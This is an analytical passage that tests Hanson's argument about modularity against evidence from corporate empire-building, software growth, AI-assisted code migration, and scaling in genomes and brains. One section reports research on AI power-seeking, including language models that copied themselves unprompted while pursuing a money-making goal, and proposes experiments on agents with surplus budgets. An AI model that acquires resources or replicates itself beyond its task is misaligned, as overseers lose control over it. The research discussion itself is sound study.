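The chief executive owns 1% of the company, so her shares lose £800,000 of the £80 million. But her pay rises by £300,000 a year because she now runs a larger company. If she stays for five years, she gains £1.5 million in pay and ends up £700,000 better off, ignoring tax and interest. If she owned 2% of the company, she would lose £1.6 million on her shares, and the deal would leave her £100,000 worse off.

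### Executive pay and firm size

The example depends on pay rising with size. Bebchuk and Grinstein tested this in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay* (2005), controlling for each company's share performance. They ranked chief executives by how much each had increased the number of shares outstanding over the previous three years, which is one way to expand a company. The top quarter earned one-third more than the bottom quarter. They also found that pay rose after companies grew but did not fall after companies shrank, so an executive who later had to reverse an expansion would tend to keep the raise.

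A more innocent explanation for higher executive pay at large companies is that they compete harder for talent. If a better chief executive raises a company's value by 1%, that is worth £10 million to a £1 billion company and £100 million to a £10 billion one, so the larger company can outbid the smaller. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested this explanation in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, using data from the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2009, average firm value fell by 17% and executive pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

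These findings are compatible, because a fall in the whole stock market is different from one manager's decision to shrink a company. The empire-building theory depends on how an executive's decision to expand affects her own pay, which Bebchuk and Grinstein come closer to measuring. Their result is still a correlation, and boards may give able executives both higher pay and more freedom to expand, in which case the expansion did not cause the raise.

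### What acquisitions did to shareholders

*Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2005) measured how American companies' market value changed over the three days around their acquisition announcements. From 1998 through 2001, the buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with 1.6 cents per dollar in the 1980s. Gains to the sellers did not make up for this. In deals where the target was also a public company, buyer and target together lost $134 billion.

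A few deals caused the whole loss. Of the 4,136 acquisitions in those four years, 87 cost the buyers' shareholders more than $1 billion each and $397 billion in total, while the other 4,049 produced a combined gain of $157 billion. The average acquisition raised the buyer's share price by a fraction of a percent, because that average weights small and giant deals equally. But the 87 deals used 43% of all the money spent, so they greatly affected how large the biggest firms became.

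The companies behind these deals had very high share prices, and investors had welcomed their earlier acquisitions. As Moeller and colleagues note, this fits Jensen's later suggestion that a high share price gives managers more freedom to keep buying after they run out of good targets. His original theory, about spare cash, fits less well because these companies held no more cash than other buyers. Their shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar spent. A worthless purchase would lose only one dollar per dollar spent, so investors must also have lowered their estimate of the buyer's existing business. A bad deal does not prove that the manager was selfish, because an overconfident manager can overpay while trying to serve shareholders.

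Shareholders also lost money on acquisitions outside the late 1990s. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* reports that over two decades, shareholders lost 5.9 cents per dollar their companies spent on buying public firms, while the average purchase of a private firm produced a gain. So acquisitions in general do not destroy value, but companies have often paid too much to absorb another large company.

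### Conglomerates and oil companies

In the 1960s many American companies bought businesses unrelated to their own, partly because antitrust law made it hard to buy competitors. ITT, which had started in telephones, bought Avis car rental, Sheraton hotels, a bakery and an insurance company. Many of these conglomerates later sold much of what they had bought, and ITT split into three companies in 1995. The break-ups alone are weak evidence that managers were building empires mainly for themselves, because a reasonable strategy can also fail or go out of date. Investors at the time also viewed the conglomerates more favourably than people might in hindsight. The economist John Matsusaka found in 1993 that buyers' share prices had tended to rise when they announced diversifying acquisitions in the 1960s.

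Jensen found a clearer case in the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for the top 200 firms in one survey. But people were using less oil, so the industry had too much capacity and needed to shrink. Managers kept spending heavily on exploration instead of paying the money out to shareholders. By some estimates, each dollar they spent on finding and developing oil yielded from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value.

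Investors seem to have noticed that oil companies were spending too much on exploration. In a study that Jensen cites, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration spending between 1975 and 1981. Industrial companies' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment, so investors did not object to all spending. The oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought Marcor, a retailer, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric, a manufacturer. Jensen counted these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he blamed bad luck for part of the failure. The case supports his theory better than the deals of 1998–2001 do, because the oil companies had surplus cash and lacked good projects to spend it on, and the theory requires both.

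### Takeovers, debt and competition

A takeover can remove managers who waste money. If a company would be worth £1 billion under good management but trades at £800 million, an outsider can buy it, replace the managers and keep the difference. Sometimes the threat of a takeover is enough to curb the waste. Phillips and Unocal, two oil companies, cut spending and paid more to shareholders under pressure from possible buyers, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20% and 35% of market value. Acquisitions can therefore reverse a firm's excessive growth as well as cause it. The largest companies had little to fear from buyers until the 1980s. Jensen, in *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, counted only seven deals worth more than $1 billion before 1980, but 36 in 1985 alone.

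Creditors also restrain managers. Managers can cut a dividend, but if the company misses a debt payment, its lenders can take it to bankruptcy court. A company that borrows money to buy back shares therefore commits its managers to paying out future cash. In the studies Jensen reviewed, share prices rose by 21.9% over two days when companies exchanged debt for ordinary shares, and fell by 9.9% when they did the reverse. Debt is less useful for a fast-growing company with many good projects and no spare cash, because it already has to ask investors for money regularly, and they can examine its plans each time.

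Competition for customers should also discourage waste, since it pushes prices towards the lowest average cost at which anyone can supply the product. Jensen thought this pressure was often weaker in new activities and in those that earn unusually high returns.

### Managers who prefer a quiet life

If managers want to run larger firms and fear of takeover holds them back, removing that fear should make their firms grow. Bertrand and Mullainathan could test this because many American states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. One could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a Delaware company and the other by a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both factories faced the same local economy, but the law protected only the Delaware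 company's managers.

Using data on American manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant change in the size of protected firms. The yearly chance that such a firm would close or sell a plant fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 9%. The chance that it would build or buy one fell by a similar amount, from about 6.5%. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar workers, while productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that the typical manager prefers a "quiet life", free of hard decisions about closing old plants and opening new ones. The only sign of active empire-building they found was that employment in head offices and other support offices rose by roughly a tenth.

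They also argued that studies of acquisitions give a different impression because such studies look at managers who chose to buy something, and so are bound to include more empire builders than a sample of all managers would.

The test works only if the laws made managers feel safer, and later research casts doubt on that. In *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry (2018) argue that the effect of each law depended on other laws, court rulings and the defences a company already had. Many of the companies had strong protection under earlier state laws until a Supreme Court decision effectively ended it in 1982, so takeovers were already difficult during part of the "before" period. In a 2015 draft, they re-examined seven outcomes that previous studies had linked to the laws, such as return on assets and capital spending. When they controlled for the legal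 background, four of the effects were no longer statistically significant.

Baker (2022), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, found little evidence that state antitakeover laws consistently changed what firms did. The likely reason is the "poison pill", which lets a board offer discounted shares to all shareholders except a hostile bidder. A board can adopt one after a bid appears, so managers had this protection whether or not their state passed a new law. Karpoff and Wittry, in *Corporate takeover defenses*, report that more than 99% of mature firms now have at least one of six common types of takeover defence.

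If the laws changed little, we can't infer much about what managers want from the fact that firms didn't grow afterwards. Wanting a quiet life remains a plausible motive. A manager who avoids hard decisions leaves a firm about as large as he found it, even when it ought to shrink, while an empire builder pushes it past its efficient size. The evidence supports the reader's objection for some managers, especially those with plenty of money and few good projects, but not for managers in general.

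### Leaders who want larger AI systems

Like other corporate managers, the leaders of AI companies gain income and status from what they run and often spend other people's money, so the evidence on pay and acquisitions applies to them with some adjustments. A founder who owns a fifth of a company bears far more of the cost of waste than the chief executive in the example above. But if he also holds most of the votes, no outside buyer can remove him.

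If Jensen is right, a company that must ask investors to pay for each new data centre faces more scrutiny than one that can use the profits from its other products. But investors monitor companies poorly when they are too optimistic themselves, as the share prices of the late 1990s suggest.

Heavy spending with low returns does not prove that a manager is building an empire. USC Marshall's *Why “Inefficient” AI Spending May Power Future Growth* put expected global spending on AI infrastructure at more than $1.5 trillion for 2025, when only about 5% of firms using AI reported clear productivity gains. It also described research in which companies that invested heavily in new technologies despite low returns often drove later growth. A leader who wants a bigger firm and one who foresees later growth might build the same data centre, and outsiders may need years to tell them apart. Spending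 by oil companies in the early 1980s was easier to judge because their industry needed to shrink.

Political leaders may want larger AI systems for prestige or military power, but the evidence from companies applies much less to governments. The usual checks on managers are missing, because nobody can take over a badly run government and taxes can fund a programme that no customer would pay for. Legislatures, courts and elections may replace those checks, but studies of American companies do not measure how well they work.

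Ambitious leaders would mainly affect ownership and control. They might buy rivals, or bring more computing power and users under their direction. But several leaders with the same ambition could each build too much, leaving several oversized organisations and no dominant one. Their ambition would not determine whether the AI they own has broad scope or a modular internal structure.

### AI systems that acquire resources

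An AI system might also enlarge what it controls. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, as Bostrom did later, that money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable AI may seek them whatever its designers built it to do. An AI built to prove theorems could prove more with twice as many computers. It would have this reason to expand even without any interest in pay or status, so studies of executives' rewards are not evidence about whether it would do so.

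The principal-agent problem does carry over to AI, but the dispute about the quiet life shows that it predicts little by itself. Poorly monitored managers may buy too many companies or avoid decisions altogether, depending on what they want. Similarly, a poorly monitored AI might gather resources or do as little as possible, depending on what its training has led it to pursue.

Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised the resource-seeking argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in certain simplified environments, most possible goals make it best to keep many options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The proof covers agents that pursue their goals perfectly, and it counts all the goals an agent could have. Developers do not pick goals at random, so the result does not show how likely a trained system is to behave this way.

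Experiments on AI systems are more direct evidence. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether language models pursue intermediate aims that nobody gave them. They reported cases in which a model told to make money pursued aims such as copying itself. These cases show that models can do this without being asked, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use or whether they would continue if refused more resources.

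Jensen's theory suggests an experiment with AI agents. A manager with surplus cash can expand without asking anyone, and so can an AI agent with a large unspent budget and permission to rent computers. Researchers could give agents a much larger budget than their task requires and record whether they leave the surplus alone or use it to obtain more resources.

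## How large software systems grow

Hanson's other historical case is software. He likened people who expect one unified AI to novice programmers. Experienced programmers mostly agree with him, with good reason, that large programs need internal structure. But some of the largest and most carefully divided programs are also single systems under a single authority, which limits what we can infer about AI from the comparison.

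### Why connections multiply

A program has many parts that use one another. If a programmer changes how one part stores dates, every part that reads those dates may stop working. In a program without internal structure, any part might depend on any other. With n parts, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each part can pair with n − 1 others and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice.

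10 parts: 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs

1,000 parts: 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

A program with 1,000 parts has 100 times as many parts as a program with 10, but 11,100 times as many pairs of parts. The larger program's programmers could group its parts into 50 modules of 20 and let each pair of modules interact through only one link.

Pairs inside modules: 50 × (20 × 19 / 2) = 9,500

Links between modules: 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225

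Total: 9,500 + 1,225 = 10,725

Grouping the parts removes about 98% of the possible connections. Most pairs of parts in a real program never interact, so these figures are upper limits. But without structure, a programmer can't tell in advance which pairs are safe to ignore.

Fred Brooks applied the same formula to people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He had managed the development of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system. The project employed more than a thousand people at its peak, but the system was late, cost several times the estimate and performed badly in its first releases. Brooks pointed out that if everyone on a task must coordinate with everyone else, three workers need three times as many conversations as two, and four need six times as many. New recruits also take up the time of the people who train them. Adding people to a late software project therefore tends to make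 it later, which programmers call Brooks's law.

Brooks tried to keep his programmers coordinated by giving them all access to a workbook that described the whole system. After about six months the workbook was five feet thick, and the daily updates averaged two inches of paper.

### Choosing where to divide a program

Modules help only if programmers can change one without changing the others. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (David Parnas, 1971; better-known journal version, 1972) showed that an obvious way of dividing a program can fail this test. His example was a small program that takes a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes an alphabetical index in which each line appears once for every word in it.

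The obvious design gives each step of the work its own module. One reads the lines, another produces the rearranged versions, a third sorts them and a fourth prints the result. All four work directly with the lines in memory, so a programmer who changes how the lines are stored has to rewrite every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module handles storage and the others get words and letters from it through a fixed set of commands, so the same change affects only that module. The two designs have almost the same number of modules, so the difference comes from where Parnas put the boundaries.

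Parnas advised designers to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then hide each one inside a single module. Separate groups can then write different modules with little need to communicate. Brooks at first thought this "information hiding" was dangerous, because he wanted every programmer to see the whole design. In the 1995 edition of his book, he conceded that Parnas had been right.

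Parnas's method also requires the designer to predict which decisions will change. If she guesses wrong, a later change will affect many modules. Hanson is right that a large program needs internal structure, but programmers have to find a good structure and often have to revise it.

### Why Linux kept growing

Even a well-divided program becomes harder to change as people add to it. Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of OS/360. Brooks reported their finding that the number of modules rose steadily, while the number that programmers had to alter for each release rose exponentially. Lehman later proposed several "laws of software evolution", one of which holds that a program's complexity increases as people change it, unless they also work to reduce the complexity.

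Statistical work on Lehman's cases suggested that the amount added in each release falls with the square of the program's size, so a program that has doubled in size adds only a quarter as much in its next release. This is roughly what we would expect if a team of fixed size had to check every pair of parts, because doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs.

Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu (2000), in *Evolution in Open Source Software*, expected Linux to follow this pattern. Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which manages the computer's memory and hardware. Hundreds of programmers had contributed to it, many of them unpaid and with little central planning, so Godfrey and Tu thought that its growth would slow. They measured 96 versions released between 1994 and 2000 and found that it had sped up. This formula fitted the main development versions very closely:

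Lines of code = 0.21 × days² + 252 × days + 90,055

"Days" is the time since version 1.0, and the line count excludes comments and blank lines. The formula gives about 552,000 lines after 1,000 days and 1,434,000 after 2,000. Linux therefore gained about 462,000 lines in the first thousand days and 882,000 in the second.

The explanation was the kind of code programmers were adding. More than 60% of the latest version was drivers, which let the kernel operate devices such as network cards. A driver must work with the kernel but seldom with other drivers. If 500 drivers each have one link to the kernel, there are 500 links, whereas 500 parts that could all affect one another would form 124,750 pairs. The central parts of the kernel remained small. Any working copy of Linux also needed only 15% to 50% of the source files, because no computer contains every device.

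Thorsten Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that the Linux kernel passed 20 million lines in mid-2015 and 40 million in early 2025, and that more than half of the code is still drivers. By July 2026 it had more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*. Nearly 6.4 million of those lines are in the driver for AMD graphics chips, which is almost three times the size of the entire kernel in 2000.

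Godfrey and Tu's formula would give about 32 million lines for mid-2026. Linux actually has about 30 million, excluding comments and blank lines, if these still make up 28% to 30% of the files as they did in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because the newer count includes types of files that Godfrey and Tu left out, but Linux's growth has clearly not slowed in the way the older studies would have predicted.

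Linux's growth is consistent with Lehman's law, which allows for programmers who keep a system in order. Line counts also do not measure how much work each new line took, and far more people contribute to Linux now than in 2000. Linux is also unusual, because accelerating growth is rare among open-source systems, whose code anyone may read and change. Many of them grow at a steady rate. Godfrey and Tu mention that the maintainers of the programming language Perl had begun a massive redesign because they found the existing system almost impossible to maintain. Still, Linux shows that a program can become enormous if most of the additions barely interact.

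### How organisations shape their programs

Programmers can also restructure a program that has become tangled. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin compared Linux with the web browser Mozilla, which began as a commercial Netscape product. They estimated how far a change in one file could spread through each program. If file A uses file B and file B uses file C, a change to C may require changes to B and then to A. Averaged over all files, a change in the first public version of Mozilla could reach about 17% of the program, compared with about 5% for Linux. After a redesign in 1998, the figure for Mozilla fell below 3%.

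The two programs may have started out so different because their developers communicated differently. The programmer Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that an organisation will design systems whose structure copies its own pattern of communication. If three teams in different cities write a program together, every link between their parts requires a conversation between cities, so the teams will tend to write three parts with few links. A team in one room can let every part depend on every other, because anyone with a question can ask a colleague in the room.

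MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested Conway's law on pairs of programs that did the same job. In each pair, one program came from a company whose employees worked closely together and the other from a scattered open-source community. The open-source program was more modular in every pair. In the most extreme case, a change in one component could spread eight times as far in the company's program as in the open-source one.

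The result fits Conway's law, but a program's structure could also shape the organisation that develops it. Volunteers can contribute to a modular program without learning all of it, so open-source projects with tangled code may fail to attract volunteers and never become successful enough to be included in the comparison. The redesign of Mozilla also shows that an organisation's structure does not permanently determine the structure of its programs.

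If programmers make software modular partly because communication takes effort, then AI copies that communicate more easily than people might write programs with less internal structure. They would still have to deal with changes that spread from one part of a program to another.

### Modular programs under one authority

The history of software supports Hanson's claim about internal structure much better than it supports any conclusion about owners or decision-makers.

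Linux is highly modular, and its ownership is dispersed, since thousands of contributors hold rights in the code and its licence lets anyone copy it. But control over the official version is centralised. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, has the final say over what goes into it, though he relies on other maintainers to review most changes. As Godfrey and Tu explain, the originator of an open-source project is normally free to accept or reject contributions. Dissatisfied developers can take a copy and start a rival version. FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD, three operating systems with a common ancestor, arose from splits of this kind. The licence gave their developers the right to split off, which modular code alone would not have done.

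Companies can combine modularity with much tighter control. In *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (2016), Rachel Potvin and Josh Levenberg described how most of Google's programmers, more than 25,000 people, worked in one shared store of about two billion lines of code. The code was divided into many projects, and particular employees had to approve changes to each part. But Google owned all the code and set the rules for it, and an employee who disagreed with those rules could not take a copy and start a competing company.

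Modularity may even help a central authority to run a larger system. Brooks thought that a system's design should come from one mind, or from a few people who agree, because users find a consistent design easier to understand. He therefore separated the architects, who decided what the system should do, from the many programmers who built it. If a chief architect only has to understand how the modules connect, she can direct far more code than she could read.

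An AI system with many specialised modules could likewise have one owner and take instructions from one person. It might be easier to inspect than an AI without clear parts, because people could test each module separately. But easier inspection would not give anyone outside the organisation the means to resist the system.

### The limits of human programmers

Some difficulties in this history came from human limits. Brooks's programmers could not absorb a five-foot workbook, which an AI could read in a fraction of the time. But if fifty parts of a program rely on one way of storing dates, changing it can break all fifty, whoever wrote them. An AI might find and repair them faster, but it would still have to check all fifty.

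A recent project suggests how much faster AI can make work on a large software system. Bun, a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Instead, he supervised about 50 automated workflows in which up to 64 copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, worked at the same time. The new version passed the entire test suite after 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000.

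Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in presenting the project well. But he also reports its faults, including 19 known cases where the new version broke something that had worked, all since fixed. There is some outside evidence that the new code is in use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside Claude Code, an Anthropic product that runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

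The copies of Claude also had trouble coordinating. Two minutes after they started on the full set of 1,448 files, some of them ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Within each workflow, one copy wrote code and at least two others checked it for mistakes. The reviewers saw the proposed changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that they would judge the code independently.

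Sumner also split the program, which had effectively been one unit, into about 100 units so that the Rust code would compile faster. The hardest errors came from circular dependencies, where two units each need the other. Removing these dependencies exposed about 16,000 further errors, which the copies then worked through one unit at a time. The need for faster compilation does not depend on how much code a person can remember, and AI programmers using the same tools would share it.

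The project is a weaker test of whether AI can manage without structure, because human programmers had already decided what Bun should do and how to divide most of it. The copies translated that existing design almost line by line, and they could test their work with a suite of about a million checks. A better test would ask AI systems to design a large program and keep changing it for several years, because the problems Lehman described build up over many releases. Even that test would not show whether the trained models themselves need modules, since it would only cover programs that AI systems write.

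### From writing code to releasing software

Sumner's project was unusually easy to check. In ordinary software development, faster coding has so far produced a much smaller increase in finished products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their activity changed.

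The next table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. A commit is a recorded set of changes, a pull request is a request for other developers to review changes and add them to a project, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Measure of output | Output with AI tools, relative to output without them |
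|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and this work is 0.25, a low value, which means that extra AI output cannot easily replace the human work. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions.

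A simplified version of their model shows what such a low value implies. Suppose that finished output depends equally on the amount of AI-written code, A, and the amount of human review, H, and that both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

Output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows indefinitely, output rises by only 26%, because human review limits it.

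The estimates come from developers who chose to adopt AI tools, so some of the increase in activity may reflect projects they were about to start anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by matching developers who had been similarly active beforehand. Their data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use, which could mean that the extra apps are poor or that people haven't discovered them yet.

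This bottleneck is a limit on people's time, and it may ease. Bun's tests did much of the checking that human reviewers would have done, and copies of Claude reviewed one another's changes. Sumner read only some of the code. If other developers come to trust automated checks as much, releases could catch up with the code that AI writes. The GitHub data give no evidence that the programs would then need fewer modules, because Demirer and colleagues measured how much software people produced, not how they structured it.

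## Scaling in genomes, brains and bodies

Hanson gave no data for his claim on Overcoming Bias that biological systems resemble firms and software. The claim matters to his argument because the limits of human minds cannot explain the structure of a bacterium or a brain. Biologists have measured how regulation and communication change with size in bacteria and brains. Some of their results fit Hanson's claim, but large animals are highly modular and can still behave as single units.

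### Regulatory genes in bacteria

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for making a protein. Some proteins do chemical work, such as digesting sugar. Others attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. The genes for these proteins are called regulatory genes. When a bacterium meets a new food, it uses its regulatory genes to turn on the genes for digesting it.

Erik van Nimwegen's *Scaling laws in the functional content of genomes* (2003) used more than 100 sequenced genomes to measure how the number of genes for each kind of task changes as the total number of genes grows. In bacteria, the genes for metabolism remained a roughly constant share of the total. The number of regulatory genes grew almost with the square of the total, with an estimated exponent of 1.87.

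The table follows an imaginary bacterium that has 100 regulatory genes when its genome contains 2,000 genes.

| Total genes | Regulatory genes if the exponent is 2 | Regulatory genes if the exponent is 1.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| 4,000 | 400 (10%) | 366 (9%) |
| 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 1,336 (17%) |

If the share of regulatory genes keeps rising, the genome must eventually stop growing usefully. Croft and colleagues (2003), in *Is prokaryotic complexity limited by accelerated growth in regulatory overhead?*, put the ceiling roughly where the burden of extra regulation outweighs the benefit of the other genes added with it. With an exponent of 2, about 10 of the next 100 genes in the 2,000-gene bacterium would have to be regulatory. That figure would rise to 50 at 10,000 genes and to all 100 at 20,000 genes, where further growth would add no other abilities. Croft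 and colleagues considered whether new levels of control could avoid this limit, but argued that each new level needs its own regulators. A chain of shops that appoints regional managers to supervise its shop managers has the same problem, because it must then pay and supervise the regional managers too.

The cause of the pattern is disputed. Croft and colleagues argued that the number of regulators should follow the number of possible pairs of genes, the same arithmetic that makes unstructured programs hard to change. Van Nimwegen rejected such models in a 2004 paper, *Scaling laws in the functional content of genomes: Fundamental constants of evolution?*, because he thought a survey of what real regulators do made them "highly implausible". One regulator often controls a group of genes, so a bacterium does not need a separate regulator for each pair.

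Van Nimwegen's own explanation starts from the fact that genomes grow mostly by accidentally duplicating existing genes. Natural selection keeps some of the duplicates and removes others. If it keeps duplicated regulators at twice the average rate, their number doubles twice, or quadruples, while the whole genome doubles once. He speculated that selection favours regulators because they work like switches. Ten switches have 1,024 possible combinations of on and off, and an eleventh raises that to 2,048, so each extra regulator might greatly increase the number of ways a cell can respond to its surroundings. He also found that two-component systems, bacteria's main means of sensing their environment, increase at about the same rate as regulators.

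If Croft and colleagues are right, bacteria have a diseconomy of scale like the one in Hanson's argument, whereas van Nimwegen's account makes the extra regulators largely a benefit. A company might similarly hire more managers because its staff have become harder to coordinate or because it has entered more markets, and an outsider could not tell which from the number of managers alone.

Even a real ceiling would apply only to cells organised like those of bacteria, which are prokaryotes and have no nucleus. Animals, plants and fungi are eukaryotes, whose cells keep their DNA in a nucleus. Van Nimwegen estimated an exponent of only 1.26 for eukaryotes, so doubling the genome multiplies the number of regulators by about 2.4, but he had few eukaryotic genomes and warned against drawing many conclusions from them. *Inherent size constraints on prokaryote gene networks due to "accelerating"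 growth* argues that eukaryotes cannot be enlarged prokaryotes and must regulate their genes by new mechanisms. Similarly, a limit measured on the size of today's AI systems might not apply to a different design.

### Wiring in larger brains

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, consists of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter, which contains the long fibres that connect distant areas. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, reported that larger brains have more white matter in proportion to their grey matter. The fibres have to be longer in a larger brain because the areas they connect are further apart.

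Bush and Allman (2003), in *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex*, measured the relationship in 45 species of mammals and found an exponent of 1.28 for the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. Take a brain with 100 cm³ of grey matter and 40 cm³ of white matter there, and give it ten times as much grey matter:

Grey matter: 10 × 100 = 1,000 cm³

White matter: 10^1.28 × 40 ≈ 19 × 40 ≈ 760 cm³

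White matter in proportion to grey: 10 × 40 = 400 cm³

The larger brain has 720 cm³ more white matter than the smaller one, and it would not need half of that increase if white matter grew only in proportion. White matter makes up 43% of the tissue in the larger brain, compared with 29% in the smaller one.

The increase would be far greater if each neuron stayed connected to the same fraction of the others. With ten times as many neurons, each would need ten times as many connections, so the total would rise a hundredfold. A brain with ten times the volume is also about 2.15 times as wide, so the average fibre would be about 2.15 times as long. Fibres of the same thickness would then take up 215 times as much space instead of 19 times. Longer fibres also delay signals, and thicker fibres are faster but take up even more space.

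Brains avoid most of this overhead by processing more information locally. In *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling*, Changizi (2001) calculated that the percentage of neurons each neuron connects to falls as grey matter grows, with an exponent of −1/3. Ten times as much grey matter would cut the percentage by slightly more than half. But the network's diameter, the number of steps needed to cross it from one neuron to another, stays at about two, so a larger brain doesn't split into isolated pieces.

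The size of the effect depends on the animal. For monkeys, apes and humans, *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* gives an exponent of 1.18, which would produce about 605 cm³ of white matter in the example instead of 760. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* (2019) found no universal relationship across mammals. Rodents and primates also differ in how much the cortex grows as it gains neurons. The exponents in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (2013) imply that a cortex with ten times as many neurons would be about 45 times as large in a rodent and about nine times as large in a primate.

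The brain is still the best biological evidence for Hanson's claim about internal structure. Larger brains are harder to wire because distances are longer and there are more possible connections, and neither problem depends on what a human designer can remember. Computer chips also send signals over physical links, so very large AI systems may benefit from local processing for a similar reason. But an animal with more local processing in its brain is still one decision-maker, so the comparison is no reason to expect dispersed control.

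### A bacterium compared with Linux

In *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems*, Yan and colleagues at Yale (2010) compared the regulatory network of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with the call graph of the Linux kernel. Links in the regulatory network run from a regulatory gene to each gene it controls, while links in the call graph run from a function, a small piece of code with one job, to the other functions it calls.

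*Linux Versus E. coli* (Zimmer, 2010) explains how the team sorted the genes and functions into three levels. A "master regulator" controls others but is not controlled itself, a "middle manager" both controls and is controlled, and a "workhorse" controls nothing. Both networks are hierarchies, but they have very different shapes. Master regulators and middle managers make up less than 5% of the genes in *E. coli* and more than 80% of the functions in Linux. A workhorse gene typically has one regulator or a few, whereas a workhorse function in Linux is typically called by many others.

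Only 5% of the modules in *E. coli* overlap, compared with 80% in Linux. When the temperature rises suddenly, for example, a master regulator in the bacterium switches on a group of genes that overlaps little with the groups other master regulators control. A module here includes everything that a top-level function sets in motion, so two Linux drivers that never call each other still overlap if both use the same function to reserve memory. The high overlap in Linux is therefore compatible with the evidence that it grew so large because its drivers barely interact.

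Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to what each system's development favours. Programmers save effort by reusing functions that already work. But one fault in a shared function can disrupt every module that uses it, so programmers have kept adjusting the functions that many others depend on. Bacterial genes change through random mutation rather than careful adjustment. A mutation in a gene shared by many modules could disable them all and kill the cell, so natural selection favours bacteria with separate modules and leaves the most connected genes little room to change.

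AI developers are closer to programmers in this respect. They can test a shared component, find a fault and correct it, so there is less reason to keep modules apart than in evolved organisms. Developers may still want separation for safety, but they have to choose it and accept duplicated work.

Other comparisons have found more resemblance. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* describes a study by Sergei Maslov and Tin Yau Pang of which components survive in bacterial genomes and on Linux computers. According to R&D World's *Researchers find surprising similarities between genetic, computer codes* (2013), they used 500 bacterial species, 200,000 software packages and more than two million computers, and found similar patterns of survival. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (2020) reports that the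 packages in Debian, a Linux-based software collection, form a sparse and highly modular network, like many gene networks. These studies looked at whole packages, whereas Yan and colleagues looked at functions inside the kernel, so Linux resembles a genome more at the level of packages than at the level of functions. Bacteria may also be unrepresentative of life. Zimmer notes that a typical human gene has many switches, and that the human network may be more top-heavy than *E. coli*'s, with more overlap between modules.

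### Why the cells of a body cooperate

A large animal is highly modular. A surgeon can replace a kidney without changing the heart, and a liver cell and a neuron do different work. Yet almost every cell carries the same genome. In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that only 10% to 20% of the protein-coding regions are active in any particular cell. He uses this to suggest that specialised AI copies could all keep the same general knowledge, because storing it would take few resources.

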